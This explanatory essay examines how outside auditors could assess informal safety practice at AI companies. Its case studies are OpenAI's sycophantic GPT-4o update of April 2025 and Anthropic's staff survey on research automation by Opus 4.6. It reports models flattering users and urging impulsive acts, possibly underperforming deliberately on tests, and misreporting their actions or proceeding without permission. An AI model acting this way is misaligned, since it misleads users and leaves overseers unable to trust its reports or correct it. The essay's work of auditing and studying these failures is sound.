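# Informal safety practice inside AI companies and whether outside auditors can assess it

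## What informal safety practice is and what an audit can normally see

Informal safety practice is the safety work that an organisation does not document. It includes unwritten rules that everyone follows, the judgement of experienced staff, and the habits that determine how much attention a warning gets. Every hazardous industry has it. It is especially important in artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable systems still write most of their own safety rules, and the staff who apply those rules often have to work out what a test result means as they go.

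In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company plans to release a new model on a Thursday. Under company policy, the model may be released with its usual safeguards only if it scores below a set threshold on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and it scores well below. On Tuesday, a researcher who has run this test on every model for three years reads the transcripts and finds that the model stopped partway through several long answers that the previous model would have finished. A software fault may have cut the answers short, the prompts may have suited the old model better, or the new model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. The researcher has to decide whether the score can be trusted and whether to raise the concern two days before the launch.

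The written rule doesn't help here, because the model has passed. An auditor who arrived a month later would find the test, the pass mark, the score and a signature, all in order. The file would not show why the transcripts looked odd, whether people at this company rerun a test on a hunch, or what happened to the last person who delayed a release.

The policy in this example is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The details differ and the companies revise them, but each framework lists capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, describes levels at which the company must act, and links those levels to safeguards and decision-makers.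 Outside evaluators, who are independent of the company, also examine some models. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, among other things. Apollo Research, a British group, tests whether models deceive the people who run them. Government testers include the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of this work examines the model. An auditor in the stricter sense checks a company's claims against a standard, and recent proposals for frontier AI auditing would extend such checks to the company's practices.

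### Tacit knowledge

The researcher's suspicion is tacit knowledge, a term from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the observation that there are "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can keep balance without being able to explain how, and may even ride well while holding a wrong theory of it. Recognition is also a tacit skill. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use the list until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated when investigators showed him photographs of a suspected accomplice, and recognised the man only from a film of him walking about.

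Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A doctor attends to an illness by relying on dozens of small signs, without attending to the signs themselves. If the doctor attends to the signs one by one, they stop working as clues, much as a word loses its meaning when repeated twenty times. Polanyi argued that a teacher's words always leave a gap that the pupil has to close by intelligent effort, so he rejected the objection that people must be able to put skills into words because they teach them. Analysing the separate movements of a skill can help a learner, but nobody acquires the skill from them alone.

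People can be right and still give a wrong account of why, which is a problem for an auditor who relies on interviews. Polanyi cites experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at volunteers and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The volunteers came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Polanyi admits that this is a narrow laboratory effect. Still, it makes it unsafe to reject an expert's judgement because the stated reasons are poor. It is also unsafe to accept the judgement because the expert feels sure. Cyclists who make a mistake fall off, and doctors usually learn what happened to the patient, but a researcher who trusts a bad test score may never find out. Years in the job may therefore not have trained the researcher's judgement.

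The sociologist Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge by studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser through contact with people who had already built one. Collins thinks "tacit" covers three kinds of knowledge. The simplest is relational, which Collins describes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that the other person doesn't know. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle, which science could in principle spell out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person gets it by sharing the group's life. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins sees no way, given current knowledge, to put collective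 tacit knowledge fully into words.

Bodily skill matters little in a software company, but the other two kinds of knowledge matter a great deal, and the invented case mixes them. Any engineer could tell a newcomer in a sentence that an old piece of testing software sometimes cuts off long answers, so that is relational knowledge. Knowing how many odd transcripts are too many is closer to the baker's tolerance. Collins stresses that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to anyone who lacks them, because in each case the newcomer has to spend time with someone who knows. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational. An outsider should therefore be slow to accept that a practice can't be explained, since it may only be that nobody has asked the right question.

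### Safety culture and safety climate

"Safety culture" is the usual name for what tacit knowledge leaves out, namely how much people care and what their colleagues will think of them for acting on what they know. The term dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used it in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The panel first defined it in a later report, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists know as INSAG-4. The report defines it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and in individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

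The panel insisted that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically. It also expected managers to respond to a description of good culture with "But this is what we do already", so it added questions to discuss with staff about whether they follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, and whether a careful attitude earns respect from management and peers. The IAEA offered its longer list of questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against using it as a yes-or-no checklist.

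The work of Edgar Schein, a psychologist of organisations at MIT, helps explain why a checklist would disappoint. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) distinguishes three levels of culture. Artefacts are at the surface, where a visitor can see or hear them, and include the office layout, the way people address each other, company records and published statements of philosophy. Values are the next level down, and are the reasons members give for what they do. Basic assumptions are at the bottom. Members take them for granted, and they govern what members notice. On this scheme, a safety framework is an artefact that states values, so it is easy to obtain but is weak evidence of what staff assume.

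Schein (1983), in *Organizational Culture*, explains how assumptions form. A founder or leader proposes a way of doing things. If it solves the problem, the group repeats it, and after enough success people no longer think to dispute it and stop noticing it. According to Schein, a sign that an investigator has reached such an assumption is that informants refuse to discuss it, or think the investigator "insane" or "ignorant" for raising it. Bringing an assumption to light takes both an insider who holds it and an outsider who asks about it, which is a demanding condition for an audit. Schein notes that consultants see things that companies hide from researchers, because a company that has asked for help gains by being open. An auditor who may publish an unwelcome finding cannot count on the same candour.

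Schein also warns that a company may not have a single culture. A group needs a stable membership and a shared history to form a culture, and units within the same organisation can hold conflicting assumptions. A young AI company that hires quickly may have several safety cultures, or teams too new to have any.

"Safety climate" is an older and narrower term than "safety culture". The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980, and researchers usually use it to mean employees' perceptions of safety at one time. A definition by Cooper and Phillips, quoted in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, ties it to "a particular moment in time". Scholars still disagree about whether climate is part of culture or culture creates the conditions in which a climate appears. *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and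 colleagues, 2022) compared 492 journal papers on climate with 649 on culture and found that the climate papers concentrate more on building and validating questionnaires.

Schein calls climate "only a surface manifestation of culture". Questionnaires are limited as a way to study the underlying culture because whoever writes the questions must choose the topics in advance, without knowing whether they are the ones that matter in this company. Open-ended interviews do better, as does ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods watching a group at work.

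### Four types of informal practice

These ideas overlap, and an auditor needs something simpler to work with. The table sorts informal practice by the obstacle that an outsider meets.

| Type | Invented example from an AI company | The obstacle for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rules that staff could state if asked | Testers rerun any evaluation in which answers break off early | Someone has to think of the question |
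| Skilled judgement | A researcher senses that a low score comes from a weak test and not from a weak model | The expert can give a verdict but only some of the reasons |
| Shared assumptions nobody notices | Everyone takes it that only a proven fault can move a launch date | Staff do not see it as an assumption |
| Habits that contradict the written rule | Reviewers sign before they have read the results, which always arrive late | Staff know about it and have reason to keep quiet |

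Unwritten rules and contradictory habits are both relational knowledge in Collins's sense, since staff could easily describe either, but they are less willing to describe contradictory habits. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) records a 2024 workshop at which the management scholar Amy Edmondson listed reasons people keep safety concerns to themselves: oppressive hierarchies, the fear of seeming incompetent, and the fear of a reputation for negativity. An employee who has to admit to a stranger that the team skips a step faces all of these and may also risk being disciplined.

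Habits can also change type. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, retells the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept a degraded state as normal because nothing visibly bad follows from it. A few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in cold weather, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. This closely fits Schein's account of learning. People know at first that a shortcut is a shortcut. After enough uneventful repetitions they no longer see it as one, so they will leave it out even when they answer an auditor honestly.

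A gap between work as written and work as done is not always a bad sign. Staff sometimes depart from a rule because it is unworkable or because they have found a safer way. The IAEA considers local practices that staff develop to improve safety an excellent measure of their attitudes. An auditor who finds a departure has to look beyond the written rule to learn why staff adopted it.

### Design and operation

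Auditors also distinguish between a control's design and its operation. A control is any step meant to prevent or catch an error, such as a rule that two senior researchers must review the test results before a release. It is well designed if it would prevent or catch errors when competent people carried it out as written. An auditor can judge this largely by reading the rule and thinking about how it might fail. Whether the control operates depends on whether people have actually carried it out properly over some period.

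An auditor needs different evidence to show that the control operates in practice. The auditor may check a sample of past releases for dated comments from both reviewers, watch a review take place, or repeat the step independently. Asking staff whether they do it is not enough. Under the American standard for auditing companies' financial controls, the auditor also considers whether the person who performs the control has the authority and competence to perform it effectively, which the second reviewer's signature does not establish.

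In financial work, an auditor can often check a step by repeating it. If the auditor adds up the same invoices and reaches the same total, the clerk did the sum correctly. This works less well for AI. In the invented release, an auditor who reran the test would probably get the same low score, but the researcher doubted that the score could be trusted. To judge that step, the auditor would have to know whether the reviewers understood the test, had time to read the transcripts, and could have stopped the launch.

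Better record-keeping would help. Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to be able to trace a system's behaviour back to the decisions that produced it, as builders and aircraft makers do, and they observe that software teams record such decisions inconsistently at best. They also say that documents prove nothing by themselves. A working safety process needs records, but a company can produce them as a ritual, and a large volume of irrelevant paperwork can hide risk better than no paperwork. Similarly, a company can appoint an official critic and show the role on its organisation chart, but this doesn't change the risk if the critic lacks independence, information or influence over decisions. Experiments on teams support this, since an assigned devil's advocate has limited effect when the others see the dissent as a formality.

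### Whether culture can be assessed at all

Some sociologists think that attempts to assess safety culture start from a mistake. Silbey (2009), in *Taming Prometheus*, reviewed how scholars and the press use the term and found three conceptions of it. Some writers treat culture as an attitude that causes safe or unsafe acts, and others as something that managers can engineer. Silbey rejects both in favour of a third view, that culture is both the product of what people do and the setting in which they do it. On this view, culture can't be separated from what people do and used as a tool to prevent accidents. Silbey also argues that talk of safety culture tends to focus on the attitudes of workers with the least authority and obscures conflicts of interest higher up.

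The history of the term gives this criticism some support. The 1986 report that introduced the term blamed Chernobyl mainly on the plant's operators, and in 1992 the same panel revised its account to give much more weight to the reactor's design. The criticism fits the 1991 report less well, because there the IAEA starts its assessment with senior management and treats culture as flowing down from them.

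Kroll and colleagues apply the argument to AI, using Silbey's image of engineers who treat culture as an operating system to be installed. In their view, culture can make a safe act permissible without ensuring that it happens. A junior pilot may feel free to overrule a captain, but whether that helps depends on whether the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Similarly, staff at an AI company could speak up readily while managers reopen the argument every time and usually win. A survey that measured only whether staff speak up would still rate that company highly.

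*Development of a New Index to Assessing the Safety Culture* tries to improve on questionnaires by using an audit, built on Schein's model, to weight a series of indicators. This reduces the dependence on staff opinion, but even careful weighting doesn't remove Schein's difficulty that an artefact is easy to record and hard to interpret. A score also gives people a reason to manage the score. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding workers for an accident-free record can teach them not to report accidents.

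The IAEA gave the best reply in 1991. It said that attitudes are intangible but lead to tangible behaviour, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes behind it. Silbey's critics and allies can both accept that attitudes affect behaviour, since a culture that nobody can install still has effects. The claim that behaviour can be used to test attitudes is weaker, because the same act can come from different attitudes. A team may rerun a doubtful test because it is careful or because it knows an auditor is present.

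An assessor therefore does better to trace what happened each time a concern conflicted with a deadline than to grade the culture. This means finding out who raised the concern, who heard it, what evidence they asked for, and whether the date moved. In the invented case, the assessor would find out whether the researcher spoke up on Tuesday and what the company did on Wednesday. The difficulty is that there are few such cases to study. A nuclear plant runs every day and gives an observer a steady supply of small decisions, but an AI company makes major releases much less often, and only some of them will involve a concern that conflicts with a deadline.

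## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, when testers' unease was overruled by the metrics

One real release comes close to the invented case, and OpenAI has described it in some detail. On Thursday 24 April 2025 the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version flattered users and praised their bad ideas. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI tried to reduce this behaviour by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

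In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term user feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and admitted that some of its own testers had sensed a problem before the launch.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of everything else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers to make those answers look better than they are. This matters here because OpenAI used ratings from ordinary users both to train the update and to decide whether to release it.

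### What each check measured

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

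The update then went through the company's usual checks before launch.

| Check | What it measured | What it returned for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across to experienced staff who spend time talking to it | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style |
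| Safety tests | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentioned no result that stood in the way of a launch |
| Small-scale user trials (A/B tests) | Thumbs up and down, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff call the spot checks "vibe checks". The people who do them know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, well enough to apply it without looking it up. OpenAI says the work also takes "judgment and taste", so the checks rely partly on tacit knowledge. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made that work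 part of its release process.

OpenAI's metrics were favourable, but testers were uneasy about the update. The company considered holding it back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", but launched it because users had liked the model, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call".

### How clear the warning was

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later gave a different account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update, and the one that did best in user trials became known as HH. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the product team.

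A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the vibe check. One member told the reporters that the team thought HH was off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. They could both be true if staff discussed flattery in a chat channel but never recorded it as a test finding. But the company had an interest in remembering the warning as vague, as did employees who had lost the argument in remembering it as clear. The dated messages in the channel would probably settle this, but OpenAI has not published them.

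An auditor would want to know whether the testers had only a vague feeling or had named a fault, because the two call for different responses. Once someone has said "this version flatters people", colleagues can check by putting the same few hundred prompts to the old and new versions and counting the fawning replies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. If the employees' version is right, OpenAI's mistake was failing to measure the reported flattery before the launch, more than trusting numbers over judgement.

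### Whether the promised changes held

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when user trials looked good. It said it would give spot checks more weight in final decisions, add tests for sycophancy, consider an early trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

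OpenAI soon began testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety testing report published with its next main model in August, gave GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's standard version 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that the grader scored well. The trials with real users are therefore better evidence, though OpenAI ran those too.

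Other problems still got past the release process. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of psychosis or mania. The version of GPT-5 that had been live since August gave acceptable answers in 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. An update on 3 October raised the figures to 98% and 93%. OpenAI had built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores do not describe ordinary use, but they show that the company could still release a model before anyone had a formal test for a serious weakness.

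The next release was a harder test of the new policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) disclosed in November that both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on the offline test for emotional reliance, and that the Instant model also did slightly worse on mental health. OpenAI launched both models despite these results. Early measurements on real traffic were mixed and mostly uncertain, and the Instant model still did better than the August version. OpenAI had promised to consider such problems as blocking, but not to block a launch over every small decline, and it has given no threshold that would let an outsider determine whether it broke that promise. The software developer Simon Willison, in *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

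Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. According to Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, an August memo announced that the Model Behavior team, with roughly 14 researchers, would join the larger group that handles the later stages of training. That may put people with a feel for the model closer to those who can fix it, but they also report to the head of the group whose work they judge.

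The best evidence that behaviour can now stop a launch is from September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Before 2025, OpenAI had mostly just tracked behaviour problems of this kind. But the company had test results to support cancelling Astra, whereas in April 2025 the metrics had favoured launch. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists two evaluations on which it did worse than its predecessor.

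OpenAI came nearer to acting on unease alone in March 2026, when it indefinitely shelved an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* summarises press reports that the company cited a lack of hard data on the effects of such chats. Its wellbeing advisers had been "unanimous—and furious" in January when it said it would go ahead. Investors were also worried, so it is hard to tell how much the advisers' judgement influenced the decision. No public case yet shows OpenAI holding back a model that had passed its tests because experienced staff disliked how it behaved, which was the subject of its May 2025 promise.

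### Foresight or luck

Many readers of the May account concluded that the testers' tacit judgement had caught what the procedure missed, and that it should have had formal standing, perhaps even a veto. Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest miss was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks.

There is a good argument for this that doesn't rely on hindsight, and anyone at OpenAI who knew how the company had trained the update could have made it on 23 April. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the user trial then counted thumbs-up ratings too. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in such a trial, so the good result was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. Only the testers judged the model against the Model Spec by talking to it at length.

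One objection is hindsight bias. People who know how an event turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was, and they remember the warning that came true. Experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many models, if only because a new version differs from the one they are used to. OpenAI gives no figure in either account for how often its testers had such feelings, or how often the model then turned out to be fine.

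How reliable testers' unease is as a warning depends heavily on the missing figure, which is how often they feel uneasy about sound updates. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault and that testers feel uneasy about 8 of those 10. If they also feel uneasy about 45 of the 90 sound updates, their unease is justified 8 times in 53, or about 15% of the time. If they feel uneasy about only 5 of the sound updates, it is justified 8 times in 13, or about 62% of the time. The GPT-4o episode is equally consistent with both cases.

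Testers can also miss things. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. If the testers had let GG through without complaint, that counts against their judgement. It might also explain why HH seemed only slightly off to some of them, since they would have been comparing it with a model that already flattered users, an example of what Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance.

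The hindsight objection is a strong argument against letting testers veto a release, but a much weaker one against letting them delay it. OpenAI said that April that 500 million people used the product each week. At that scale, even if testers' unease is right only 15% of the time, it justifies spending a few days reading transcripts, though it may not justify cancelling the release.

### A log of hunches

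To assess the testers' judgement, an auditor would need a record made before anyone knew the outcome. Every tester would make an entry for every version, even if they noticed nothing wrong, because otherwise the auditor could not count the problems they missed. Each entry would give the date, the version, what the tester noticed and how likely they thought a serious problem was. The log would also record what managers decided and why. After a fixed period, someone who had not seen the entries would judge how the model had turned out, using criteria the company had set in advance.

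An auditor could then count how often testers' unease was justified, how often it was a false alarm and how often they missed a fault, and compare those counts with the formal tests' record. The auditor could also check whether managers treated justified unease differently from false alarms.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) tells a story that resembles an entry in such a log. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in ChatGPT's answers asked colleagues to include the words in a check of verbal habits. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Some months later the habit came back more strongly, and staff traced it to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but two-thirds of the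 mentions of "goblin". By then GPT-5.5 was in training, and it picked up the habit too. A trivial oddity had pointed to a real fault in training. But OpenAI told this story because the researcher's hunch led to a finding, and it would have had little reason to write about a hunch that didn't.

Lists of incidents have the same bias. The Irish Times' *'You do not answer to corporations or governments'* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI used a new reporting framework to disclose six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Such a list is useful, but it leaves out the occasions when someone worried and nothing was wrong.

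Even a complete log would grow slowly. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and five entries are too few to draw conclusions from. Adding the many candidate versions that are never released would help, but these often have no outcome to record, and the same is true whenever a hunch stops a launch. One remedy is to keep the rejected versions and run later tests on them, much as OpenAI ran its new mental-health tests on the August model in October 2025.

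A company may also have legal reasons not to keep such a log. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for, among other things, its records on sycophancy. A log of dated warnings that managers had overruled would help those investigators, and employees who expect a lawyer to read their entries may leave out the awkward ones. An auditor would therefore have to compare the log with chat messages from the same weeks.

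## Anthropic's use of staff judgement to decide whether AI can automate research

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model, its most capable at the time, could do the work of the company's own researchers. Most of the tests Anthropic had built for this purpose were no longer useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

AI that can do research by itself could make technical fields advance much faster. Anthropic wrote in its *Risk Report* (2026) that this could upset the balance of power within and between nations, and could lead to catastrophe if the AI also had dangerous goals. The company watches AI research especially closely because rapid progress in that field could produce further risks.

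The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the release set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company must then make an affirmative case, a reasoned argument that it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. A researcher's job has no fixed list of tasks, so someone has to decide how much of the job a model must do to count as fully automating it, how much extra software the model may use, and how long engineers get to build that software.

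Automated tests were enough to settle whether weaker models could automate research, because a model that failed them plainly couldn't. But Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", according to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *The Memo* (2026). In one experimental set-up, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a 100-fold threshold. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an analysis of the system card, Anthropic associates even a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work. Passing such tests still doesn't show that a model can automate research, which includes choosing what to work on and noticing when a result looks wrong.

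Anthropic decided to meet its policy's requirement for models over the threshold by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. This reduced the harm that could result if staff had wrongly judged the model to be below the threshold.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic shared the survey questions with METR, and many of the public details come from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The question METR considered most important was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model run code and carry out long tasks. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

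Eleven of the 16 participants chose that answer. Anthropic sent direct messages asking the other five, whose answers implied more risk, to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The Risk Report then stated that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

This was inaccurate because one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR thought the correct result was fifteen answers of under 50% and one unknown, and expected Anthropic to revise the report accordingly.

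Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers were alarming. Checking odd answers is normal, and some of the five probably had misread the question. But suppose two employees misread it and gave answers that were too alarming, while two others misread it and gave answers that were too reassuring. The follow-up would correct only the first two, so the result would look safer than what staff believed. METR adds that people may feel more pressure to reassure in a conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

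In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who called the arrangement "flimsy" and pointed to the potential for groupthink and social pressure. The respondents worked for Anthropic, whose release of the model depended partly on their answers, as the first line of the survey stated. But they had used the model on real research, which few people outside Anthropic could have done before the release.

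### METR's review of May 2026

METR concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR rated the small sample, the slanted wording and the one-sided follow-up as minor issues, and the choice of answers as a significant one.

Because "under 50%" was a single answer option, sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

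Getting better answers would help more than adding respondents. The sixteen respondents are colleagues who use the same model in the same offices, so their estimates are not independent, and a survey of sixty would have the same problem. METR did recommend a larger sample, and it asked Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model and for how long.

The survey also indicated which answer Anthropic expected. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is a level of risk and safeguards in Anthropic's policy), and its most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor respondents towards understating what the model could do.

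METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, because AI that cannot replace researchers may still speed them up enough to be dangerous. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose only the direction, progress could accelerate enormously, and a survey about drop-in replacements would not detect this. Anthropic had also assumed that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other sciences. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it.

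METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a key field. Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but that is weak evidence that the same method would catch a model that had crossed the threshold.

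The review was a pilot, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. It didn't, and it redacted nothing.

### How well people judge their own speed-up

METR also doubted that staff could estimate AI's effect on their work, because of its own randomised trial, published in July 2025. In that trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

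AI tools have improved greatly since then. In February 2026 METR reported a follow-up in which returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR suspected the true gain was larger, because many programmers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The first trial's finding on whether AI helps is therefore out of date, but the trial still shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work.

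Anthropic's own surveys give another reason for caution. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, heavy users reported that AI had multiplied their output by a median of two and an average of more than three, according to a comment by the researcher Hjalmar Wijk reproduced in *wunan's shortform*. Wijk suspected that these figures were inflated. For Opus 4.6 the median was again two, but the average fell to about two and a half, even though a stronger model is unlikely to have helped less. Individual estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain, and in a group of 16 a single answer of 700% adds 44 percentage points to the average.

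In a later survey on Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses what that number could mean. One reading is that AI is as useful to staff as being four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely, and suggested that a third party run such surveys.

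If staff tend to overrate AI's help, they may also overrate how close it is to replacing a colleague, which would make their "no" on Opus 4.6 more convincing. But the wording and the follow-up pushed staff towards "no", which makes that answer less convincing. Nobody has measured either effect at Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell which was stronger. METR was especially sceptical that people who had hardly used a model could judge the most that engineers might get out of it.

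Counting output avoids self-reports but is misleading in other ways. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to infer from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

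### A new threshold and a closer call

By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, paraphrases it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a post giving her personal view of METR's later investigation of Anthropic. In her paraphrase, a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic observes, or expects, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. This threshold deals with METR's objection about partial automation, but it also requires someone to choose a past period for comparison and judge how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

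In the public version of its second Risk Report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

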